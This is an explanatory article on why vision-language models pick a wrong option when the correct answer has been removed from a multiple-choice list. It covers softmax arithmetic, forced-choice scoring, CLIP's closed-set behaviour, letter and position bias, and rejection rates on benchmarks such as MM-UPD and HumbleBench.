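# Hallucination in vision-language models when the correct answer is missing from the options

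## What happens when the right answer is not on the list

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers also call these systems large multimodal models or multimodal large language models. They often test VLMs with multiple-choice questions, in which the model receives an image, a question and a fixed list of answers and has to choose one. These tests normally include a correct option. When researchers delete it, VLMs usually pick one of the wrong options anyway.

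Take a photograph of a street in the rain. The drops fall straight down and the trees are still. The question is "What kind of weather is depicted?", and the list offers A for sunny, B for windy and C for snowy. A person would object that it is raining. A VLM will typically return a single letter. (The still trees matter. If wind were bending them, "windy" would be a fair answer and the list would not be faulty at all.)

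A distractor is an incorrect option. An absent-answer question is one whose correct option has been removed, leaving only distractors. Ideally, the model responds with a rejection, which is any reply that indicates no listed option is correct.

### From photograph to letter

In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) reduces nearly all VLMs to three operations: encoding the input as vectors (lists of numbers), reasoning over the vectors, and decoding the result into an output. Encoding starts with an image encoder, which in a common design cuts the photograph into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels for example, and turns each patch into a vector. Further layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of grey streaks can come to reflect the umbrellas and wet asphalt around it.

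A second, much smaller component, the projector, converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a widely used family of open models, describes a projector that is a two-layer network and also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one "visual token". With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels would give 784 patches and, after compression, 196 visual tokens. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged, then trained all three together. According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, most current VLMs follow this sequence of encoder, projector and language model.

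From here on the image has no special status. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, a word or a piece of one, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how, in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". For the rain question the language model therefore works on one long sequence: the visual tokens, the question, the three options and whatever instruction comes with them. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, emits one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. If $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $T$ for the text of the request and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

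$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

When the reply is a single letter, its probability is just the probability of one token, leaving aside the marker that ends the reply. Everything the model has extracted from the photograph, the question and the list must be expressed in that one choice of token. No separate step checks whether the list contains a correct answer. The model rejects the list only if it generates a rejection instead of "A", "B" or "C".

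### Two formats, and what counts as hallucination

Visual question answering is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about images. The model either writes its own answer, such as "rainy", "it's pouring" or "a wet autumn day", in the open-ended form, or selects one from a list in the multiple-choice form. *VQA* (2015), the paper that named the task, already scored both forms.

Multiple choice is popular largely because it is easy to grade, since a correct answer is a single letter rather than text that could be worded in many ways. *Visual Riddles* (2024) is a set of image puzzles that call for common sense. Its researchers first posed the puzzles as open questions, then built a version with five options: the puzzle designer's own answer, three wrong answers (taken where possible from replies that people or models had given), and "cannot determine". They describe the change as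 a shift from a generative task to classification.

The last option, "cannot determine", means that the picture does not contain enough information to answer the question. It does not fit the rain photograph, which clearly shows the weather. The correct answer is missing from the list, so the option that fits is "none of the above".

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the usual broad definition, in which a VLM hallucinates when it generates text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. Early work mostly counted objects that a caption mentioned but the image did not contain. Later work added wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects and eventually any inaccuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, add a second standard, established knowledge about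 the world. For example, calling apples peaches is unfaithful to the image, while mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids also contradicts what people know about landmarks.

Some researchers prefer to define hallucination by its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces a shift in the VLM literature from simple mismatches towards conflicts between what a model has absorbed in training and what the image shows. On that account, the model's expectations can override good visual evidence, or the model can misperceive the image. This distinction helps explain why a model picked a wrong option, but the simpler definition of hallucination as output inconsistent with the image is enough to identify the error. The answer "A" is a false statement about the photograph only because A stands for "sunny" on the list, and researchers disagree about whether an answer given under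 that constraint counts as a hallucination.

### Three kinds of unsolvable question

The standard vocabulary for faulty questions comes from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, by Miyai, Yang and colleagues. The paper first appeared in March 2024, then in revised form at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They treat a model's answers to unsolvable questions as a form of hallucination and divide the questions into three kinds.

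The rain question as it stands is an example of an absent answer. The options suit the question because they are all kinds of weather, but the correct one is missing.

If the photograph and the question stay the same but the options become "a trumpet", "a violin" and "a drum", the result is an incompatible option list. None of the options is the right kind of thing, so one can reject the list without looking at the picture.

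If we instead restore "rainy" to the original list and replace the photograph with a close-up of a chessboard, the options now fit the question, but the image doesn't because it shows no weather.

The main subject here is the absent answer, and the other two cases serve as comparisons. The absent answer is harder to judge because its distractors are relevant, so a model can go wrong by accepting one as close enough. In an incompatible list, the options are unrelated to the answer, such as a trumpet when the answer is rain. Miyai and colleagues include these lists to measure a model's basic capacity to withhold an answer when fine differences between options don't matter. With a mismatched image, the problem is between the picture and the question rather than in the list, and the model has to notice it.

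Deleting the correct option can leave another acceptable answer on the list. Miyai et al. give the example of a question about the relationship between people in a picture. With "friends" gone, "colleagues" is still on the list and might well be true, so they removed such questions by hand. They also found that some questions already included the option "can't judge", which a model could choose either because the image was unclear or because no other option was correct. They reworded it to refer explicitly to a lack of information in the image. Without these corrections, the test would penalise sensible answers.

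Researchers have also studied a related case, in which models decline to answer because they lack the knowledge. But a model may know the answer even when it is missing from the options. For example, it could identify the rain with complete certainty and still be given a list with no correct option.

### Three explanations for one wrong letter

Suppose the model returns C, snowy. The letter alone does not reveal what went wrong, and the candidate explanations point to quite different repairs.

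The encoder may have lost the thin streaks of rain, or the language model may not have used the visual tokens that carried them. The model could then mistake pale flecks against a dark street for snow. In that case the missing option matters little, since the same model might have chosen "snowy" even with "rainy" on the list.

The model may instead have recognized rain and chosen the nearest option. Of the three words, "snowy" is arguably the closest, since rain and snow both fall from clouds. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same failure in video questions, describes this as selecting the most plausible candidate when real understanding would lead to the conclusion that no option is valid. Miyai and colleagues give an unusually clear example, in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, described a relationship in nature as predatory and then chose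 "competitive" from the list. Poor vision cannot explain that reply, because it includes the correct description.

The remaining possibility is that the model treated the request as an instruction to choose one of the options. Wang and colleagues suggest that models answer as if the correct answer must be among the candidates, and that long training on multiple-choice tasks may have given them a "forced-choice bias". Ordinary test prompts make this plausible. The standard prompt in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) calls for exactly one uppercase letter. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the reply must be only the text of "the correct option from the list above", which presupposes that the list contains one. A model that picks an option in response to such a prompt is following its instructions, so if this explanation is right, the prompt's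 writer is partly responsible for the error.

Each explanation predicts something different. A model that still answers "snow" when asked about the weather without a list has a problem with perception, while one that answers "rain" probably does not. Changing the list or the request can separate settling from obedience. If musical instruments replace the weather words, a model that was settling for a near match no longer has one, but a model that treats the request as an order should still return a letter. Adding a sentence that permits rejection should improve the obedient model the most.

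None of these tests fully separates failures of perception from failures of comparison. Both can happen together in a faint drizzle, where the visual evidence for rain is weak and a plausible distractor can win more easily. A model may also describe an image differently when it is given a list of options. The distinction is still useful for choosing a fix, because a better image encoder won't help a model that already detects the rain, nor will a reworded prompt help one that misses it.

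### Incomplete lists in practice

Outside of tests, nobody deletes the correct option on purpose. Lists are incomplete because the people who write them cannot foresee every case.

The most worrying example is a list of diagnoses that omits the correct one. Chen and colleagues illustrate medical hallucination with a chest X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19, which a VLM identified as healthy. If a model were given the same image and asked to choose between "healthy", "rib fracture" and "collapsed lung", it would have no option for an infection. "Healthy" might well be the closest fit, but that answer would stop anyone from looking further.

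Species lists have a more systematic gap. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* notes that real-world entities, including animals and plants, follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. A list of the fifty most likely animals at a wildlife camera will cover most of the photographs but omit most of the rare species, which tend to be the ones a biologist cares about. The Qwen team also gave less prominent entities a smaller share of the training data. An unusual animal is therefore liable to be both missing from the list and unfamiliar to the model, in which case two of the three explanations would apply at once.

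As Vo points out, a VLM's output can be a structured record for other software to read, and such a record may have fields that accept only certain values. Suppose an insurer's form allows only "hail", "fire" or "collision" as the cause of damage to a car, and the photograph shows a car damaged by a flood. The software will reject a blank field or a sentence about water, but it will accept "hail", even though that is wrong.

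In all these settings, a wrong pick looks like any other answer. A reader might be suspicious of an open-ended reply that describes a sunny street full of umbrellas, but the letter A has no details to question. Automatically checking that the letter is on the list doesn't help, because every wrong pick passes.

When the right answer is missing from the list, the rules that turn a model's reply into a recorded answer can turn a correct objection into a wrong choice. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* takes the first valid option letter in the output and marks the reply incorrect if there is none, so "A, B and C are all wrong" would be recorded as A. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* takes the last option mentioned when several appear, so "It is raining, so not sunny, windy or snowy" would be recorded as "snowy". Both rules are reasonable for lists that contain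 the right answer, as the lists in those papers did.

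## How a model turns a list of options into one answer

Before a language model assigns a probability to a token, it computes a numerical score for it, called a logit. The option letters have scores like every other token. Considering only the letters on the list, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities is the softmax. If option $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)},$$

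where the sum runs over the options on the list. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The listed options therefore share exactly 100% between them, however badly they fit the picture.

With the correct option back in the list for the rain photograph, the model might score rainy at 5, sunny at 2, windy at 1 and snowy at 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 159.5, so sunny gets a probability of 7.4/159.5, or about 5%. Without rainy, the sum is 11.1, and sunny gets 7.4/11.1, or about 67%.

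| Option | Score | Probability with "rainy" on the list | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 5 | 93.0% | (absent) |
| Sunny | 2 | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Windy | 1 | 1.7% | 24.5% |
| Snowy | 0 | 0.6% | 9.0% |

Sunny's score is 2 in both columns, so it reflects no new evidence of sunshine, and sunny is still about 2.7 times as likely as windy. Sunny's probability changes only because the other options have changed.

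Adding the same number to every score also leaves the percentages unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give sunny the same 67% as scores of −98, −99 and −100. That 67% compares sunny only with windy and snowy, so it doesn't show whether any of the three describes the photograph.

This arithmetic is idealised because it holds the other scores fixed when an option is deleted. In a real VLM, the deletion changes the context from which the model computes those scores, and may also move "sunny" from B to A. With the option missing, the model could score every remaining letter lower, or score the first word of a rejection higher.

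### The missing factor

The 67% is a conditional probability. It is the chance that "sunny" is right, given that the list is complete, meaning that it contains the correct answer. The unconditional probability needs one more factor:

$$P(\text{option}) = P(\text{option} \mid \text{list complete}) \times P(\text{list complete}).$$

If the list has only a 10% chance of containing the correct answer, the probability of sunny falls from 67% to about 7%. Windy gets 2% and snowy 1%. The remaining 90% is the probability that no listed option is correct, so rejecting all the options is by far the best reply.

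Rejection can be the better choice even when the list probably contains the correct answer. If $c$ is the probability that it does and $p$ is the leading option's softmax probability, rejection is more likely to be right than the leading option when $1-c > cp$, or $c < 1/(1+p)$. With $p$ at 67%, the break-even value of $c$ is 60%. If $c$ is 50%, "sunny" has a 33% chance of being right and rejection has a 50% chance.

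In an ordinary exam the examiner guarantees a correct option, so $c$ is 1 and the factor drops out. Without that guarantee, the model has to estimate $c$ by comparing the list with answers that are not on it. In the rain example, if the four kinds of weather were the only possibilities, the three distractors would have about 7% between them, so the list without "rainy" would be complete with probability 7%. Multiplying 67% by 7% gives about 5%, the original probability of "sunny". But this calculation needs a score for "rainy", which a softmax over A, B and C doesn't include.

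### Hard and soft forcing

The way the software obtains a model's answer determines whether the model can express doubt about the list of options. In hard forcing, the software compares only the scores of the option letters and records the letter with the highest score. In soft forcing, the prompt asks for a letter, but the model can generate any text.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes the common version of hard forcing in tests of text models. The grader picks whichever letter in a fixed set has the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. It ignores tokens outside the set, even if one of them is more probable.

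The effect can be large. Suppose that, after seeing the faulty weather list, a model gives A a 20% chance of being its first token, B 7% and C 3%, and spreads the other 70% over words such as "It" and "None". It would probably have written "It is raining". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how researchers measure language models' reliability, distinguishes the raw probability of a letter, here 20% for A, from the probability normalised over the letters, here 20/30, or 67%. Normalising removes the probability given to other tokens, including any that reflected doubt, though some of it may have gone to spaces, punctuation and the opening words of a chain of reasoning.

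Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared letter scores with written answers in six text-only models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the two disagreed on up to 66% of survey questions. The same model's written answers to one ethics category of a knowledge test were all refusals, yet letter scoring still assigned it answers. Those refusals came from safety training, not missing options, but letter scoring would hide an objection to a faulty list in the same way. Soft forcing also varies in strength, since stricter demands for a single letter tended to reduce the refusals.

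Unprompted detection means rejecting a faulty list when no option or instruction mentions that possibility. Hard forcing accepts only listed options, like the insurer's form that allows only "hail", "fire" or "collision", so the rate of unprompted detection is always zero, whatever the model has recognised in the picture. A test can measure unprompted detection only if it lets the model write freely and gives it credit for objecting. Miyai and colleagues do this in their basic setting, where "none of the above", "I cannot answer" and the deleted correct answer all count as successes. They also warn that the usual request to answer directly with the option's letter improves standard accuracy, the score on questions whose correct option is listed, but makes models less likely to reject faulty lists.

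There is some direct evidence that models use the freedom that soft forcing leaves them. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave VLMs all 1,000 class names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and told them to choose one. The models sometimes wrote a name that was not on the list. They did so more often on the 1,345 images for which human annotators had found no correct class:

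| Model | Off-list answers, all images | Off-list answers, images with no correct class |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 42.5% |

An off-list answer can be another name for a listed class rather than a sign that the model found no correct option. Matching Qwen3-VL's off-list answers to the nearest listed name gave a correct class 39% of the time. Still, off-list answers increase in all four models when the correct label is missing, which suggests that its absence affects what they write. The effect is modest, since GPT-4o still chose a listed class, and therefore a wrong one, for about 84% of the images that had no correct class on the list.

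Kisel and colleagues saw no off-list answers in multiple-choice questions with four options, but those questions always included a correct option. They treat off-list answers as a nuisance and convert each to the listed class with the most similar name. This is sensible for measuring classification accuracy, but when the correct answer is absent, it would turn soft forcing into hard forcing by replacing the model's off-list reply with a listed option.

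### Why "none of the above" is not an ordinary option

Adding a none-of-the-above option lets a model reject all the other options, even under hard forcing. The softmax treats this option like any other, but verifying it requires more checks. "Sunny" can be checked against the photograph on its own, whereas "none of the above" is true only if sunny, windy and snowy are all false. Mistakenly accepting any one of them leads to the wrong answer. If a model correctly rules out each distractor 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reject all the distractors 86% of the time when there are three, but only 60% of the time when there are ten.

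A model can match "rain" to streaks and wet asphalt in a photograph, but "none of the above" has no visual content to match. Whether it is correct for a given photograph depends on the other options in the list, so its score has to depend on their scores.

In a softmax, the score of "none of the above" is a threshold that another option must exceed to be chosen. If it scores 3 in the rain example, "rainy" wins with 83% when it is on the list, and "none of the above" gets 11%. Without "rainy", "none of the above" wins with 64%, ahead of "sunny" at 24%. Any threshold between 2 and 5 would give the correct answer for both lists. In a faint drizzle, however, "rainy" might score only 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the model would then choose "none of the above" even though the correct answer is on the list, an error called a false rejection.

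In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested models on photographs of birds and dogs, with written descriptions of similar species or breeds as options. They removed the correct description and offered "none of the above" as option D. On birds, when the descriptions didn't name the species, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose D only 3.2% of the time and InternVL2.5-8B 17.7%. On an easy set of dog questions, where the other options came from unrelated domains, both models chose D almost every time. Evidently they could use "none of the above" when the other options were easy to dismiss, so unfamiliarity with the phrase can't explain the failure on birds.

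Then the researchers left the correct description in place and added "none of the above" as a fifth option. InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy on birds fell from 61.4% to 55.7%, which they attribute to unnecessary rejections. The model rejected the options too rarely when the correct description was missing and too often when it was present, so changing a single rejection threshold could not have fixed both problems.

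The same study found that VLMs tend to choose longer options. Their accuracy fell by 2 to 38 percentage points when the correct description was the short one. "None of the above" is four words next to several full descriptions, so its length alone could explain some of how rarely models choose it.

### CLIP and the closed-set assumption

The simplest example of a forced choice is CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, along with the many classifiers that share its design. Researchers also call these vision-language models, but they match images with text and don't generate text, so they are not VLMs in the sense used so far.

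*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a vision-language model classifies an image. One encoder turns images into vectors, another does the same for text, and training places the vectors of matching images and texts close together. To classify a photograph, the user inserts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]". The model measures the similarity between the image vector and each text vector, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the label with the highest similarity. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on those classes.

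The softmax arithmetic is an idealisation for a VLM, but it is exact for CLIP. CLIP encodes each label separately, so deleting "rainy" doesn't change the similarities for "sunny", "windy" and "snowy". CLIP also can't generate text to say that none of the labels fits, so given a photograph of a chessboard and those three weather labels, it will return one of them.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines the closed-set assumption as the belief that no classes exist beyond a predefined set. For example, a model trained on cats and dogs treats every input as a cat or a dog. Open-set recognition is the harder task of classifying the known classes correctly while flagging inputs that belong to none of them.

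Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that CLIP is still restricted to a limited set of classes, despite being trained on text and images from across the internet. That set is now the list of labels the user supplies, rather than the classes in the training data. A CLIP-style classifier may call a trumpet a drum if "trumpet" isn't on the list, even if it can recognize trumpets when that label is available.

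Their experiment is close to an absent-answer test with 999 distractors. They showed six classifiers 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, first with all 1,000 labels available and then with the correct label removed. With the full list, the classifiers were right 62% to 79% of the time. Without the correct label, all 50,000 of each classifier's answers were necessarily wrong. The open question was whether the classifiers' scores could reveal these errors.

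### Where to set the threshold

Refusing answers with a low softmax probability can fail when a distractor closely matches the right answer. A cutoff of 80% works for the rain photograph, where the leading option has 93% on the complete list and 67% on the faulty one. But if "snowy", the closest distractor, scored 4 instead of 0, "rainy" would get only 70% on the complete list, and the software would refuse a correct answer. With "rainy" deleted, "snowy" would get 84%, and the software would accept a wrong one. The close match lowers the right answer's probability when both are listed, and gets most of the probability when the right answer is removed.

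Miller and colleagues found a similar overlap in practice. When they set the threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with the best-performing score for each classifier. For CLIP, that means roughly 34,000 of the 50,000 forced errors were still accepted. When they required 95% of accepted answers to be correct, no classifier kept more than about 11% of its correct answers. The mix of one complete and one faulty list per photograph is artificial, and a setting with fewer faulty lists would give higher precision, but the two groups of scores would be just as hard to separate.

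They also added decoy labels to the list. Adding 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" cut the errors of one classifier, ImageBind, from 50,000 to about 22,900, because it now assigned many photographs to a decoy. It also assigned decoys to some photographs it had previously labelled correctly, so its accuracy on complete lists fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. When they added related nouns instead, both ordinary accuracy and the ability to detect unlisted classes declined as the list grew.

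In these tests, raw similarity was usually worse than the relative measures at detecting that the correct label was missing, even though softmax discards the absolute level of the scores. The relative measures carry some information because a photograph without its correct label often resembles several wrong labels about equally, which flattens the distribution. They fail when one distractor stands out, as "snowy" did.

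*Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) reports the same pattern when the candidates are images instead of words. The task is to identify one of 306 small bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław by comparing a photograph with reference photographs. Kargın made a statue "unknown" by removing all its reference photographs. A raw-similarity threshold that accepted 90% of known statues also accepted 67.4% of unknown ones with CLIP and 43.8% with the newer SigLIP 2. Using the margin between the best and second-best candidates reduced those figures to 59.1% and 27.7%. Newer encoders can help, but more than a quarter of the unknown statues still passed with SigLIP 2.

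Statues from the same series look alike, and classifiers in general have trouble with near matches. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study inputs that belong to none of the known classes but resemble one so closely that a classifier accepts them with high confidence. They propose accepting an image only when there is enough evidence for the predicted class itself, instead of relying on a high score. In tests on birds, aircraft and difficult ImageNet classes, this substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting known classes at the same rate. Applied to the weather list, this method would accept "snowy" only if the image showed enough evidence of snow, even if "snowy" scored higher than "sunny" and "windy".

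Judging each label on its own can also lead a model to reject correct labels. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) set an absolute similarity threshold for each of 37 CLIP-style models so that only about 5% of unrelated background images would pass for any of 553 concepts. They then checked how many genuine pairs of image and concept passed. The best model recognised 79.8% of the pairs, and 59.6% on a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better, with those from 2025 averaging 72.5% on the full set and those from 2024 averaging 74.6%.

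Further training on an incomplete list can make the bias worse. Qin and colleagues consider a wildlife project that adapts a classifier using unlabelled photographs and the names of its target species. The classifier labels the photographs itself, so it gives unlisted animals the names of listed species, and the next round of training treats those labels as correct. The tuned model then tends to label the omitted species as ones from the original list, even after the user adds the missing names.

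### Preferences for letters and positions

In a VLM, one can write a letter's score as $z_i = e_i + b_i$, where $e_i$ is the evidence from the picture for that option and $b_i$ is a bonus for its letter or its place on the list. A bonus of 1 for A matters little when the evidence strongly favors another option. If "sunny" is option A in the original four-way example, "rainy" still gets 86% of the probability. When three options have equal evidence, the same bonus gives A 58%.

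In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) measured models' preferences for particular option letters or positions at three levels of difficulty. They made questions harder by using wrong options that resembled the correct description. To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, they also labelled the options D, C, B, A from top to bottom. On easy questions, the models chose each letter about as often as they should. On hard bird questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have, regardless of A's position, and it favoured 1 when numbers replaced the letters.

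InternVL2.5-8B showed only a slight preference for A, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B preferred both certain letters and certain positions. Reversing the labels cut its accuracy from 98% to 43% on a set of aircraft questions of medium difficulty. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored close to 100% with either label order, so the problem doesn't affect every model, even within one family.

The result also depends on whether the software reads the model's written answer or its scores for the option letters. For five of the six text models in the 2024 comparison by Wang, Ma and colleagues, written answers stayed more consistent than letter scores when the order of the options changed. When the prompt included an example ending with "Answer: C", letter scoring selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

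All the questions in the 2025 vision study contained a correct option, so the link to absent answers is an inference. It is reasonable because deleting the correct option often removes the only strong evidence on the list, which gives the bonus more influence over the choice. The researchers estimate the bonus from questions without meaningful content and from a tenth of the real questions, then subtract it from the scores. This raised LLaVA's accuracy by as much as 21 percentage points on one set of dog questions. When the correct answer is missing, the same correction could at most replace one wrong letter with another, because the corrected scores still cover only the letters on the list.

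## How the failure is tested and how often it occurs

A fair test mixes questions whose correct answer is missing with ordinary ones and reports how a model does on each. Without the ordinary questions, a program that always replied "none of the above" would get a perfect score. The main benchmarks for still images all include both kinds, but they combine the two results in different ways, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first.

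### MM-UPD and its matched pairs

Miyai and colleagues built a benchmark, MM-UPD, to test models on their three kinds of unsolvable question. They started from MMBench, an established set of multiple-choice questions about images that covers abilities such as reading text, locating objects and predicting what will happen next. Some of its questions can be answered without the image, so the researchers removed those that GPT-4 could answer without seeing it, then removed a few more by hand.

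The researchers created absent-answer questions by deleting the correct option. They excluded questions that started with only two options, because deletion would leave only one. After manually checking for distractors that might also be right, they had 820 questions covering 18 abilities.

To make the incompatible lists, the researchers shuffled the option lists among the questions, which produced 919 items. To make the mismatched images, they removed questions that would suit almost any photograph, such as "Which one is the correct caption of this image?", and then shuffled the pictures, which produced 356 items. They checked both sets for accidental matches.

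They also considered MMMU, a harder benchmark, but rejected it because models still got too many of its ordinary questions wrong. If a model can't answer the ordinary version of a question, researchers can learn little from its failure to reject the faulty version.

MM-UPD asks the model each question several times, shifting the options by one place each time, and the model passes only if every answer is correct. This makes passing by luck rare, since someone guessing among four options would get all four rotations right about once in 256 attempts. It also penalises inconsistency. A model that rejected a faulty list 80% of the time, independently in each of four rotations, would pass only 41% of the questions. Real answers aren't independent across rotations, so the actual penalty is smaller, but it is still a good reason not to compare MM-UPD's percentages with those of tests that ask each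 question once.

The benchmark has three prompt settings:

- Base presents only the image, the question and the options.
- Option adds "None of the above" to the list and asks for the letter alone.
- Instruction adds a sentence to the prompt: "If all the options are incorrect, answer F. None of the above."

For mismatched images, the added option or sentence refers to an irrelevant image instead. The ordinary questions get the same additions, so the prompt doesn't reveal which version the model has received.

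Only Base measures whether a model notices without prompting that the correct answer is missing, and its scoring is lenient. A reply that gives the deleted answer counts as a success, so the Base score includes replies that never mention a problem with the options. GPT-4o-mini classifies the replies that simple matching can't.

The main measure is dual accuracy, the share of question pairs in which the model answers the ordinary version correctly and also rejects the version with the answer missing. Both the program that always rejects and a model that never rejects would score zero. In the Base setting, GPT-4o answered 80.2% of the ordinary questions correctly, rejected 52.3% of the absent-answer questions, and did both for 45.6% of the pairs. These figures imply that it rejected the absent-answer version of 57% of the questions it could answer and only 34% of those it couldn't, so its rejections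 were evidently related to whether it could answer the ordinary version.

Miyai and colleagues use a model's standard accuracy under MMBench's original letter-only prompt as the ceiling for its dual accuracy. This ceiling is approximate because the prompts differ. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, scored 85.4% on the ordinary questions of the mismatched-image set in the Base setting, slightly above its ceiling of 84.8%.

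### What the older models scored

The models in this test date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are history. They do show how wide the gap was. For absent answers, the dual accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Ceiling | Base | Option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0 | 0.0 | 46.1 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
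| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 56.5 |

CogVLM2 answered 84% of the ordinary questions correctly but passed none of the 820 pairs in the Base setting, which gives no hint. It scored 46% when the options included "None of the above", so its zero in Base can't be due to a complete inability to judge the options.

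By contrast, LLaVA-NeXT-34B did much worse in the Option setting than in Base. This is probably because Option adds a way to reject the listed answers but also requires the model to reply with only a letter, which tends to discourage rejection. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the extra option.

For most of the stronger models, absent answers were the hardest of the three kinds of problem. In the Base setting, GPT-4o's dual accuracy was 45.6% on absent answers, 56.1% on incompatible lists and 65.2% on mismatched images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 32.2%, 46.1% and 71.1% in the same order, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored below 6% on all three. Close distractors don't explain errors on incompatible lists, where the options don't fit the question, such as a trumpet offered as a kind of weather.

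Ordinary benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well models rejected unsolvable questions. Across the models, the correlation between the original MMBench score and the rejection rate ranged from about 0.07 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. The correlation with dual accuracy reached about 0.65 in some settings, partly because dual accuracy also counts the ordinary questions. Closed models did better than most open ones, which Miyai and colleagues attribute partly to refusal training for commercial use.

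Unprompted rates also depend heavily on the exact request. GPT-4o scored 52.3% in Base but 1.0% on one set of video questions in the study by Wang and colleagues, whose standard prompt asks the model to choose from the options. The newer Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 1.4% on the same videos, compared with 60.6% when given a none-of-the-above option.

Researchers were still using MM-UPD in late 2026, mainly to test remedies on small models. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, started from a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL further trained on ordinary questions. With "none of the above" as an option, the model rejected 54.6% of unsolvable questions across all three kinds. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a version of LLaVA-1.6 and found it harder to improve performance on questions with absent answers than on the other two kinds.

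It is not entirely clear what a score over all three kinds measures. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained to pick out one distinction. A probe given only the question text separated MM-UPD's solvable items from its unsolvable ones with 90% accuracy, while a probe given only the image managed 54%, close to chance. On UNK-VQA, another set of unanswerable image questions, the text-only probe was near chance. Part of the text-only result on MM-UPD may be legitimate, since one can reject an incompatible list of options without the image. But the result covers all the kinds together, so a high combined score could come largely from clues in the wording, and the absent-answer score by itself is more informative.

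### HumbleBench

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a newer and much larger benchmark in which every question has five options, with "none of the above" last. The team took 4,500 photographs with detailed labels for objects and the relations between them. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the labels, captions and short descriptions, and had it write about ten questions per photograph. Four team members then checked all 41,843 drafts against the photographs and deleted 45%, leaving 22,831 questions about objects, attributes and relations.

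In the standard version, "none of the above" is the correct answer to 14.57% of the questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote four wrong options for each of these, so no correct option had to be deleted. It sometimes failed to make every option wrong. Among the attribute questions whose answer the checkers had to correct, 56% had "none of the above" marked as right although one of the other options was true.

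The revised version of the paper covers 27 models, some of them from 2026. Gemini-3-Flash has the highest overall accuracy at 77.3%, but overall accuracy is a weak test of rejection here because a model that never chose "none of the above" could still score 85%. When "none of the above" was the right answer, Gemini-3-Flash chose it 51.8% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 52.4%, the best results among the large models. GPT-5 chose it 38.4% of the time. The average was about 43% for the seven large or proprietary models and 26% for the 20 smaller open ones.

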